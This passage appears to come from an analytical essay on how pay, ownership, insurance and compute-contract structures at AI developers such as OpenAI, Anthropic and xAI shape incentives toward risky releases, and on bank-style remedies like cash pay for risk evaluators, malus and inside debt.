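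Thousands of businesses can run on the same AI model, so one flaw could also harm all their customers at once, as NotPetya did. An insurer couldn't offset such a loss with premiums from unaffected businesses, because there would be few of them. A nuclear-style pool would divide the loss among the labs, but with five members each would pay 20%, compared with about 1% per reactor in the nuclear pool. Each lab would therefore have a much stronger reason than a reactor operator to monitor the others, but one accident could bankrupt several labs just as their payments were due.

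*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* nevertheless finds that insurers have the most room to reduce harm from catastrophes that strike people other than a company's customers. Customers have less reason to punish a company whose product hurts strangers than one whose product hurts them, and managers tend to underestimate disasters they have never seen. An insurer whose business is assessing rare losses could correct both problems.

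An insurer's premium would reflect only the losses that the insurer would have to pay. American property and casualty insurers together hold a little over $1 trillion of capital, which has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure. Suppose one insurer with $100 billion of capital covered a lab that had a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss would be $100 billion, but the insurer could lose only its capital, so its expected loss would be $1 billion. The insurer would have the same convex payoff as the lab, and a premium based on its own losses would be about a hundred times too low.

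## What AI developers' own pay and ownership contracts reward

Every AI developer can lose no more than the assets it has, so its payoff is partly convex however it pays its people. Pay and ownership contracts can strengthen or offset this effect. At OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, the people with the most control mostly hold plain shares or no stake. The convex claims are smaller and depend on remote events.

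| Holder | Claim | Shape | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit, until October 2025 | Profits above the investors' caps | Convex | Controlled the company |
| OpenAI Foundation, since then | About 26% of the shares | Linear | Controls the company |
| OpenAI Foundation, since then | Warrant for further shares | Convex | None from the warrant |
| Sam Altman | Almost nothing | Flat | Chief executive of OpenAI |
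| Anthropic's trustees | Nothing | Flat | Elect most directors |
| Anthropic's founders | About 1.4% of the company each | Linear | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| Anthropic's cloud suppliers | Fixed minimum payments | Concave | None from these contracts |
| Elon Musk | About 5 billion SpaceX shares | Linear | 85.1% of the votes before SpaceX went public |
| Elon Musk | Award of 1 billion more shares | Convex | Ten votes per share |

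### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The company's first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had invested, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Profits above these caps would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, or 100 times the investment. The payoff rose with OpenAI's success up to that cap and was flat beyond it, so it was concave, like a lender's. The nonprofit would get nothing until the investors had received their capped returns, and everything after that, so it held a call option with a strike equal to the total of the caps.

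Suppose the caps totaled 100 and OpenAI had to choose between the careful and hasty releases from the first example. The payoffs, excluding staff's, would be as follows.

| | Careful release (100) | Hasty release (180 or 10), on average |
|---|---|---|
| Investors with capped returns | 100 | 55 |
| Nonprofit, above the caps | 0 | 40 |
| Foundation with 26% of the shares | 26 | 24.7 |
| Other owners with 74% | 74 | 70.3 |

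Under OpenAI's caps on investor returns, the nonprofit gained from haste while investors lost heavily from it, but with ordinary shares both prefer care. The caps gave the convex claim to the party in control, which is odd for a structure meant to restrain the profit motive. The effect would have been strong only while OpenAI was worth about as much as the caps, because far above them the nonprofit would have received every extra dollar, much as an ordinary owner does. The nonprofit's directors had no personal claim on the surplus, so the convex claim may not have influenced them at all.

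OpenAI ended the caps in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced on behalf of OpenAI's board that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control and hold shares worth about $130 billion. Those shares are 26% of the company, which implies a total value of about $500 billion.

The change made investors' payoffs less concave. If the company in the example became worth 1,000, its investors would have received 100 under the caps and would now receive 740. Their returns now keep growing past the point where the caps would have stopped them, so they have more reason to want OpenAI to win a race for a huge prize.

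The OpenAI Foundation kept one convex claim, a warrant (a long-dated option issued by the company) that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires average growth of more than 16.6% a year. A price jump that follows a risky release but fades before the 15 years are up would earn the Foundation nothing from the warrant.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times account of the Foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation had about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, apparently the warrant, so about 84% of its holding was linear and 16% convex. On these figures, the warrant gives the Foundation some reason to favor extreme growth, but it has over five times as much to lose on its ordinary shares as on the warrant.

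Almost all the Foundation's wealth depends on one company, OpenAI. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year, yet it has committed $25 billion to health research and to what Taylor calls AI resilience, meaning protection against AI's risks. It therefore has good reason to be cautious about the share price. If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, the Foundation would also have less money to repair the damage just when people needed it, a problem that no change in convexity would solve.

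### OpenAI's staff and its chief executive

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, and stock pay came to nearly half of the company's revenue. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) takes the $1.5 million figure from the Wall Street Journal and reports that it is about six times what Google paid when it went public, adjusted for inflation.

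The average measures the size of the incentive but not its shape, which depends on how the stock was split between options and restricted stock units. Two colleagues with equally large grants could therefore have different incentives regarding the same release.

OpenAI has changed one term of its equity to encourage risk-taking. Most technology companies make new hires wait 12 months before any of their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. Musk's xAI reportedly made a similar change in the summer of 2025.

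Suppose a new hire at OpenAI earns $1.5 million in stock a year, or $125,000 a month. After five months under the six-month rule, they have earned $625,000 that they'll lose if OpenAI fires them. A bold project that adds 10 percentage points to their chance of being fired costs them $62,500 on average. If the stock vests monthly with no waiting period, they keep what they have earned and risk only their future pay.

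Faster vesting at OpenAI affects an employee's risk from losing a job, which can differ from the risks to the company and the public. Researchers may use the added freedom to try an unpromising idea that turns out well, or to skip a test. Faster vesting also protects someone who annoys a manager by objecting to a release in their fourth month at the company, so it could make OpenAI either more or less careful. Competition for recruits is another likely motive for the change.

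Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI. His salary was $76,001 in 2024, and Fore cites a Forbes estimate that he was worth $3.1 billion, partly from investments in other companies. Dina reports that Altman told Vanity Fair an old investment gives him a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure." His wealth therefore barely depends on OpenAI's value (his delta) or on how volatile that value is (his vega).

His own account suggests that he is not indifferent between the careful release and the hasty one, though he should be if only pay mattered. Asked whether he does the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true" than money. Dina reports that he also mentioned how interesting and influential the work is, and a wish to be remembered for it. Rewards of that kind may go mainly to whoever finishes first. In the experiments with finance professionals, a ranking with no money attached led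 people who were behind to take more risk, and a chief executive without shares can still care about rank.

Altman now regrets declining the stock. He thinks this damaged trust, because most people can't understand why someone would do the job without stock. If he had taken plain shares, he would have more to lose from a commercial failure and more to gain from an unsafe product that sold well.

### Anthropic's votes and shares

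A trust whose members have no money at stake elects most of Anthropic's board. One of the trust's five seats is empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, identifies the four trustees as the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

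The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have a flat payoff. They gain nothing if a hasty release triples the share price and lose nothing if it ruins the company, so their decisions depend on judgment and conscience. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because the law lets the company's directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them answer to the public or align their incentives with its interests.

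Trustees have to rely on staff to learn about a model's dangers, and most staff own equity. In the Indian lending experiment, officers on the volume bonus rated loan applications as safer than their colleagues did. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants in trustees. Founders and employees, who together can overrule the trust, have large stakes in the share price.

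Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each stake was worth about $14 billion at the $58.90 per share that investors paid in the last private funding round. Options make up less than 1% of each founder's holding by number of shares, so their pay has very little convexity, but they have a very large ordinary exposure to the share price. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, also sit on the board.

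The founders vote together through a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and issuing new stock does not dilute that percentage. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The arrangement ends if the company that holds the share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

A founder can stay in that company while keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares they held when Anthropic went public. At the funding-round price, those shares would be worth about $280 million, and the founder would have the same say in Anthropic as when they held $14 billion. A founder who sold the other 98% would become a diversified investor with a controlling vote and, on Ross's theory, would probably be more willing to take risks.

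Outside investors held more convex claims before the company went public. Those in the last private round bought preferred stock, and Amazon held convertible notes. But once the shares are worth far more than the sum the notes would repay, the notes gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do. Mowshowitz attributes an accounting loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to the rise in the notes' value, and treats the notes as already converted in practice.

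Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones (Nolan, 2026). Such terms give a company a reason to take risks when it is just short of a milestone and to be careful when it is sure to reach it. Anthropic would gain less than $30 billion by reaching the milestones, because Google receives a stake in the company in return.

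### Computing bills that work like debt

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than it could pay for today. Mowshowitz estimated its commitments at roughly $800 billion from the October prospectus. In the amended version of November 10, they total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing and the infrastructure around it. Of the total, $70.7 billion is due within a year of September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

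Much of this money is due even if Anthropic doesn't need the machines. The minimum payments are $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic's customers have made few such commitments. Many can cut their use or leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

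Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, the company would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Adding the $131.9 billion it had in cash and short-term investments gives about $420 billion, not counting the money from its November share sale. That is less than the computing bill even if the company had no other expenses, so it would not be safe for Anthropic to stop growing.

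Fixed costs, like debt, magnify the gains and losses of a lab's owners. If a lab has sales of 80 and its only cost is a computing bill of 70, a 10% fall in sales cuts its profit from 10 to 2. This alone doesn't make the owners' payoff convex, and the larger swings should make a founder with all their wealth in the company more cautious.

The payoff is no longer linear once the company might fail to pay what it owes. Suppose a lab has 130 in cash and owes 450 over the next four years. A careful strategy brings in 500 for certain, after other costs. A hasty one brings in either 800 or 150 with equal odds, an average of 475.

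| | Careful | Hasty, goes well | Hasty, goes badly | Hasty, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash plus income | 630 | 930 | 280 | 605 |
| Suppliers | 450 | 450 | 280 | 365 |
| Shareholders | 180 | 480 | 0 | 240 |

The gamble costs the suppliers 85 and gains the shareholders 60, which is the risk-shifting that Jensen and Meckling described. If the company could still pay all its bills after the bad outcome, shareholders would bear the whole loss and would prefer caution.

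Anthropic doesn't seem close to default. It had about $146.7 billion available at the end of September, including undrawn credit, which by Sean's count was 2.1 times what it owed for the following year. Mowshowitz describes the company as profitable and says it has spent little of the money it has raised. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay what it owes if demand is lower than expected. The convexity would matter much more if growth stopped for several years.

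The bills also differ from a bank loan. Anthropic owes the money only as suppliers deliver the capacity, and it can cancel blocks that Microsoft fails to provide. Suppliers could rent unused machines to others, so a default would cost them less than the unpaid amount. Google and Amazon are also shareholders, so they would recover part of any value that a gamble shifted from suppliers to owners. They can monitor Anthropic's finances and have good reason to, though neither contract gives them a reason to care about harm to strangers.

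### Pledges to give the shares away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. The company's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that Anthropic would match their gifts. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares into a fund for public purposes.

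A founder who carries out the pledge at the last funding-round price will give away about $11 billion and keep $2.8 billion. If they care about what the donations achieve, they still want all the shares to be worth as much as possible. The pledge would leave them a fifth as interested in the share price if they cared only about the money they kept.

Pledges might even make people more willing to take risks. A rich person gets little extra satisfaction from a second billion dollars of their own, which is why the early employee in the earlier example turned down a release worth 130 on average for a guaranteed 100. But a second billion spent on malaria may save almost as many lives as the first. Someone who planned to give everything away, and who valued the money by the lives it could save, would take the release worth 130. Their payoff would still be a straight line, but they would lose much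 of the caution that usually comes with great wealth.

On the other hand, a person who wants to give away billions probably cares about strangers, and so may refuse to endanger them for money. The same trait could make them more willing to take commercial risks but less willing to risk harming others. We can't tell from the pledge alone which effect is larger.

### Musk's awards at SpaceX

Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in early 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX's board had granted him a billion restricted shares in January. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that he receives all 15 installments of the shares only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars.

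The conditions of such an award weaken the incentive to take risks, even though its payoff looks extremely convex. Every installment requires both meeting a market-value target and establishing the Mars colony, according to *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026). If a reckless AI release tripled the company's value tomorrow, Musk would still receive none of the award's shares. He must also still work for SpaceX when the colony reaches a million inhabitants. In June 2026, traders on a prediction market gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending any people to Mars by 2030.

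Musk already had about 5 billion shares, worth about $825 billion at the time. Suppose the award had no Mars condition, and one bet would either double the share price and release the whole award or make every share worthless. A shareholder without the award who looked only at averages would need at least a 50% chance of success to take the bet. Musk, judging the same way, would accept any chance above 5/12, or about 42%, because success would give him 6 billion shares at twice the price, equivalent to 12 billion at the original price.

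That difference is real but fairly small for an award of this size. It would shrink further if Musk were risk-averse about losing $825 billion. A manager with the same award and no other shares would accept any chance, however small.

SpaceX has also promised Musk stock for building data centers in space. About 300 million of the 1.3 billion shares in its awards to him depend on something other than Mars. The data center award is more closely connected to AI, because computing in orbit could train or run xAI's models, but it rewards a bet on rockets, solar power and cooling. If the data centers fail, SpaceX's investors lose their money and xAI has fewer machines. A failed safety test on a new model might not affect whether Musk meets the target, under any version of it.

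Musk held 85.1% of the voting power just before SpaceX went public, so no disinterested trustee can outvote him. His financial incentives therefore influence what xAI does more than a founder's incentives influence what Anthropic does, even if his payoff is only slightly convex.

### AI inside a diversified company

Google and Meta develop frontier AI but earn most of their money from advertising. The value of an employee's shares therefore depends mainly on a business that the model they work on barely affects.

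Suppose the lab in the original example belongs to a parent with other businesses worth 900. A careful release leaves the whole company worth 1,000, and a hasty one leaves it worth 1,080 or 910. If the lab stood alone, an employee with an option on 100 of its stock, at a strike of 100, would gain 40 on average from haste. With the same option on 100 of the parent's stock, the employee would gain 4 on average. The contract is just as convex, but the gamble changes the value of each dollar of stock by only a tenth as much.

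The parent's assets also restore some of the deterrence that limited liability removes. The earlier lab, with assets of 100, refused to pay 5 for a precaution against a 2% chance of doing 1,000 of damage, because its expected saving was only 2. A parent with 1,000 to lose has an expected saving of 20, so it buys the precaution. This works only if victims can reach the parent's assets, and holding the lab as a separate subsidiary might prevent that.

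SpaceX now has some of the same protection. At the merger values, xAI made up a fifth of the combined company, so its complete failure would have cost shareholders 20% of their investment instead of all of it. But a rich parent can also keep an unsuccessful lab going, for example by using advertising profits to fund further risks when lenders and investors may have forced an independent lab to stop.

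A diversified company also has a stake in the race. If people start asking chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine, Google could lose part of its main business to a rival. It would then have the incentive to gamble that a company has when it is behind, with much more than its AI division at stake. Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting shares in Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions, so other shareholders' votes are no check on such gambling there.

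Google would lose less by coming second to Anthropic than to OpenAI, because it owns part of Anthropic. Its stake was worth roughly $135 billion when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, or about 14% of the company. If Anthropic won a market worth 100 that Google also wanted, Google's shareholders would still receive about 14 from the stake, plus any profit from renting computers to Anthropic. In the examples from Tan's race model, the follower's share had to be at least 40% to remove the incentive to move first, so 14% is too small to do so.

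### What people have done at their own expense

Some AI company staff have acted against their financial interest. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose equity he valued at about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the equity. His refusal is unusually good evidence of motive because he did not know then that he would keep it.

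The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026, two months before its shares began trading. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he was among more than 100 people who protested outside the company's headquarters on the day trading began. People who resign normally lose their unvested equity and keep the rest, so resigning can cost a recent hire far more than a veteran.

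These cases show that money doesn't settle every decision, but they may not be typical, because employees who stay quiet to protect their shares don't make the news. Resignations may also make a company more willing to take risks, since the remaining staff are on average less worried than those who left.

A principled decision can also look like less of a sacrifice years later. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, though personal conflicts played a part. They gave up positions at a leading lab for a startup with no product. Less than six years later, each had about $14 billion. An observer today can't tell how much of that wealth they hoped for when they left.

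Anthropic tries to select people who would put safety ahead of their shares. It reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question may put off a few people who care mainly about money, but anyone who wants the job can guess the preferred answer, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Anthropic also advertises base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers, so they can more easily afford to lose their shares.

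OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026, which show how a company behaved rather than an individual, seem to be only weak evidence against the idea that convex payoffs push labs to gamble. A lab in a race gives up some of its lead when it pauses, but these pauses were short, and an uncontrolled model can hurt its developer as well as outsiders. An owner of plain shares who cared only about profit might have ordered the same pauses.

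Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI will put its mission first once it goes public. When the interviewer asked what would happen if the stock fell, he answered, "Then it falls." He also said OpenAI was willing to grow more slowly than it could. But he gave the interview before OpenAI had a public share price, and he would lose almost nothing himself if the stock fell. His employees, who receive $1.5 million a year, would lose a great deal, and he would have to persuade them to stay.

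Mowshowitz finds less willingness to sacrifice profit in Anthropic's prospectus. He reads it as saying that the company would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. The prospectus may understate the company's commitment to safety, since a company has legal and commercial reasons to sound ordinary in a document that sells shares. Either way, the law gives Anthropic wide discretion in weighing profit against public benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026).

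### Why the effect of pay remains hidden

There are only a few frontier developers, and they differ in many ways. OpenAI has a chief executive without shares, a foundation with a warrant and a very large consumer business. Anthropic has rich founders, disinterested trustees and many staff who joined because they feared AI. If one of them released a dangerous model and the other held one back, the difference could be due to pay, beliefs, competition or the model itself.

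Comparing a company with its own past is hardly better. OpenAI removed its investors' caps in October 2025 and its vesting delay two months later. Over the following year, its models became far more capable, its rivals grew and its valuation rose, so any change in its appetite for risk could have several causes. The two reforms also came too close together to separate their effects.

Staff, like executives, choose where to work. If people who think the danger is exaggerated take the jobs with the most equity, equity would correlate with risky approvals in the records even if nobody had changed their mind because of their shares.

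The companies could run a better test using their own records. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, and its value then dropped sharply, so people who receive options a few weeks apart can have very different strike prices for reasons unrelated to their character. If the company randomly assigned safety reviews to these people, it could check whether those with options far out of the money approved more releases or asked for fewer tests than colleagues with options deep in the money. It would need many reviews, because serious failures are rare and the reviewers' decisions would be the only frequent outcome. Staff with restricted stock units would be a useful comparison, since a fall in the share price shrinks their stake but leaves its payoff linear.

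## Proposals to change pay, ownership and the size of the prize

Most proposals for changing these incentives come from bank regulation or from plans to spread AI's profits more widely, and few target harm to outsiders. An earlier example provides a test for each proposal. A release would raise a lab's value from 100 to 103 but carry a one-in-ten chance of causing 60 in damage to outsiders, which the lab would not have to pay for. The average damage of 6 exceeds the gain of 3, so the lab should hold the release back, but all its shareholders gain if it goes ahead.

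### Cash for the people who judge risk

An evaluator with $5 million of the lab's shares would gain $150,000 from a release that raised the share price by 3%. The LessWrong post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes paying evaluators only in cash, so that they would gain nothing from the release.

The evidence for the change is indirect because it comes from the experiments with loan officers and finance professionals. Nobody seems to have compared safety reviewers paid in cash with those paid in shares.

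One commenter on the post reported the objection that an evaluator who holds equity stands to lose money by raising the alarm, so colleagues have more reason to believe the warning. Colleagues may also be more loyal to someone who shares their stake. The post's author replied that a company's response to a warning shouldn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much money the warning cost them, and that if it does, the company's system for managing risk is broken. The commenter agreed but doubted that real companies have a working system, and still favored paying evaluators in cash on balance. The reply seems right, because few people will raise warnings if they have to give up a lot of money to be believed.

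Cost is a weaker objection, because only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. Another commenter estimated that replacing the equity of a thousand mid-level staff would take an extra $600 million a year in cash, but replacing the stock of 50 evaluators would cost $75 million a year at OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025. A lab with publicly traded shares can also sell some to raise the money. Evaluators would have to sell the shares they already own, since a researcher who moves to evaluation with $10 million in equity would still have a conflict of interest, even on a cash salary.

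Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The post's author thought company leaders and safety staff most influenced risk decisions, and leaders are the people least likely to give up their shares. A commenter who wanted to remove equity from all technical and policy staff admitted this might be too expensive. A narrower rule would make it awkward for researchers to move in and out of evaluation. Evaluators paid in cash would also still depend on an employer who can fire them.

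Some alternatives in the comments would make pay more convex. One commenter suggested "windfall equity," which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that was safely and massively improving the world. Such an award is worthless without an extraordinary success, so its holder would want to gamble on one unless an independent party strictly enforced the safety condition. Another asked why companies shouldn't pay evaluators nothing until they prove a danger and then give them a huge prize. That would reward raising alarms more than judging risk accurately, and few people without other income could take the job.

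### Delayed pay and clawback

After 2008, bank regulators made banks defer part of each bonus for several years to try to stop staff from collecting it all before their mistakes were discovered. A bank can cancel deferred pay (malus) or recover pay it has already handed over (clawback).

Deferred shares keep a person exposed to the share price for longer, but this doesn't change the incentive in the test case because the damage never reaches the share price. Malus, which cancels deferred pay, can depend on the harm itself. A chief executive who owns 1% of the lab gains 0.03 from the release. If the board would cancel 0.5 of deferred pay after serious harm to outsiders, the executive would lose 0.05 on average, more than the gain, and would rather block the release. Any cancelable sum above 0.3 would have the same effect.

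Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2010), in *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking*, reach a similar conclusion about harm to lenders. In their model, a bank chief executive paid entirely in deferred shares takes the same excessive risk as one paid in ordinary shares, and the bank must also grant more shares to make up for the wait. Deferred cash does reduce risk-taking, because the executive loses it if the bank fails.

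British banks had to defer 40% or 60% of the bonuses of "material risk takers," the staff whose decisions could seriously affect the bank. The deferral usually lasted three years until 2016, when regulators raised the minimum to five or seven years for some senior staff. According to CMS (2015), banks could claw back bonuses for up to seven years, or ten if a regulatory investigation was still open.

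Regulators have since relaxed these rules. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and PRA joint policy reform for banks* (2025) reports that the minimum deferral is now four years for everyone, down from seven for the most senior managers. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) says the period fell from eight years to four, and that the most senior bankers can now receive part of the deferred money from the first year.

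### What the bankers' rules achieved

The rules changed how banks paid people, but there is little firm evidence that they made banks safer. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) followed risk takers at six large UK banks. After the 2016 change, total pay rose more for staff who had to wait longer for deferred pay than for other staff, which is consistent with banks compensating them for the delay. Banks also reduced the voluntary deferral they had applied to the same people. The affected staff were more senior, so other causes could explain part of the difference.

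Research on the original British deferral code of 2010 is mixed. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Kleymenova and Tuna, which found that UK banks' contribution to risk in the financial system fell relative to that of other British companies. The difference disappeared when UK banks were compared with European or American banks, which were facing new rules of their own.

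The same review offers some indirect support for deferring pay. In a study by Kolasinski and Yang, American financial companies whose chief executives could cash out their shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and were more likely to get into financial distress. However, the contracts were not assigned at random, so other differences between the companies may explain the result.

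Theory also suggests that deferring pay for longer is not always better. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp find in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* that moderate deferral reliably makes a manager more careful only if the manager has good enough alternatives elsewhere, and that stringent deferral makes managers less careful. Senior AI researchers have excellent alternatives, so a moderate rule might work for them. But a lab that adopted such a rule on its own would be asking recruits to wait for money that a rival would pay at once. OpenAI has instead been letting equity vest sooner. A rule that applied to every lab would avoid this recruiting problem, at least within one country.

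Europe also capped bankers' bonuses in 2014, at 100% of fixed pay or 200% with shareholders' approval. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that British banks raised fixed pay for staff near the limit, and that these employees' total pay did not clearly fall. The cap may have targeted the wrong kind of pay. Kogut and Harnal (2011), in *Did Executive Compensation Encourage Extreme Risk-taking in Financial Institutions?*, studied 117 financial companies and found that shares and options raised the probability of default, while cash bonuses lowered it. A one-off British tax in December 2009 also fell on cash-based bonuses (von Ehrlich and Radulescu, 2017).

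Britain dropped the bonus cap in October 2023. De Angelis and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment, comparing UK banks with EU banks, which still had the cap. Relative to the EU banks, top managers' variable pay at UK banks rose by 32.1%, fixed pay fell by 15.4% and total pay rose by 18.7%.

The banks' measured risk of extreme losses did not clearly rise, although the cost of insuring their debt began to rise gradually in early 2025. Their shares became 15% to 22% more sensitive to the whole market, and they borrowed more. This fits the earlier finding that option-holding executives prefer risks they can hedge.

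De Angelis and colleagues suggest that stricter capital rules may have limited extreme losses after the cap was removed. AI developers face no comparable rules, so the result offers little reassurance about convex pay at AI labs. The study also found no rise in the banks' share prices, apparently because the banks used their new freedom to outbid each other for staff. By the same logic, limiting equity pay at every AI lab could save shareholders money, since the labs now compete heavily for researchers.

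In a laboratory experiment reported in the Bank of England's Staff Working Paper No. 882, Harris, Tanaka and Soane gave 253 people investment decisions under different bonus rules. A cap and malus both reduced risk-taking when bonuses depended only on a person's own results, but much less when bonuses depended on beating others. People also took less risk when they would receive a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. Staff at AI labs follow rankings closely, so malus may work less well there than in a company without obvious rivals, and making bonuses depend on a whole team's record may work better.

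### Paying executives like lenders

Executives could hold some of the company's debt as well as its shares. In the indebted lab from the first section, which owes 60, an executive with 1% of the shares expects 0.6 from the hasty release and 0.4 from the careful one. If the executive also holds 1% of the debt, the expected total is 0.95 from the hasty release and 1.0 from the careful one, so they prefer the careful release. The two holdings together amount to 1% of the whole company, so the convexity of the shares cancels the concavity of the debt.

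Pensions and deferred salary can have the same effect, because an executive may lose them if the company fails. Edmans and Liu argue in *Inside Debt* (2011) that this kind of debt works better than a bonus paid for keeping the company solvent, because it also gives the executive a reason to care how much the company is worth in bankruptcy. They find that holding equal proportions of the company's debt and shares is usually inefficient, because executives generally need a larger proportion of the shares to have enough reason to work hard.

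Bolton and colleagues would use market prices. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a company defaults on its debt, and its price, called the spread, rises with the danger of default. They propose that

pay = w + s_E·P_E + s_D·(P̄ − P_CDS),

where w is a salary, P_E is the share price, P_CDS is the spread and P̄ is a high benchmark. In their model, the executive takes the efficient amount of risk when s_D/s_E equals 1 + R, the amount the company promised to repay on each dollar it borrowed. At that ratio, a rise in the lenders' expected loss reduces the executive's pay by as much as an equal fall in the value of the shares.

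The evidence comes from 27 American banks that had to disclose their chief executives' pensions and deferred pay for the first time in 2007. Where deferred pay was high relative to the executive's shares, the bank's credit default swap spread fell by 2.6% more than at other banks. Investors apparently expected those executives to be more careful. The sample is small, large pensions on their own made no significant difference, and the study measured investors' expectations rather than the executives' later behavior.

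AI labs have less ordinary debt than banks, but accident victims become creditors too. The lab in the insurance example, with assets of 100, refused to spend 5 to remove a 2% chance of doing 1,000 of damage. The precaution would cost an executive with 1% of the shares 0.05 and save them an expected 0.02. The executive would want the precaution if the lab also owed them more than 1.5 in deferred pay and they would lose all of it in bankruptcy.

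Debt-like pay could give an executive a reason to limit the size of a disaster, which the lab's shareholders lack. If the deferred pay ranked equally with victims' claims, the executive would recover about 10% of it if the damage were 1,000 and about 50% if it were 200. The incentive disappears if the company puts the money where victims can't reach it, because the executive then receives it whatever happens.

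The main obstacle is shareholders, who profit from risk-shifting and so may refuse to write such a contract, or may rewrite it once the company has borrowed the money. Bolton and colleagues therefore think regulators may have to require it. In the published version, Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2015) add that shareholders may not want the contract if investors can't see the risk of extreme losses. A danger hidden in a new AI model is a risk of that kind, and the price of a default swap would not reflect it.

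A regulator would also struggle to pick the right amount of debt-like pay. In *Optimal inside debt compensation and the value of equity and debt*, share values rose as companies moved towards their own predicted best ratio, whether that meant more debt-like pay or less. A single ratio for every lab would be wrong for some. In the test case, debt-like pay makes no difference because the lab stays solvent even if others are harmed.

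### Bonuses for safety results

A board can also pay for safety directly. In May 2024, after serious break-ins by foreign hackers, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of their bonuses.

That is a small part of what they earn. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, received about $79 million for the year to June 2024. About $71 million of this was stock and $5.2 million was a cash bonus, which he had asked the board to reduce because of the security failures. A 10% change in the value of the stock would have affected his pay more than losing the entire bonus.

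Penalties made Indian loan officers more careful, which gives some reason to expect that putting larger amounts at stake would have an effect. But a loan default is unambiguous and usually happens soon enough to affect the officer's pay. Disasters are so rare that executives at even a dangerous lab would collect their safety bonuses almost every year without doing anything to earn them.

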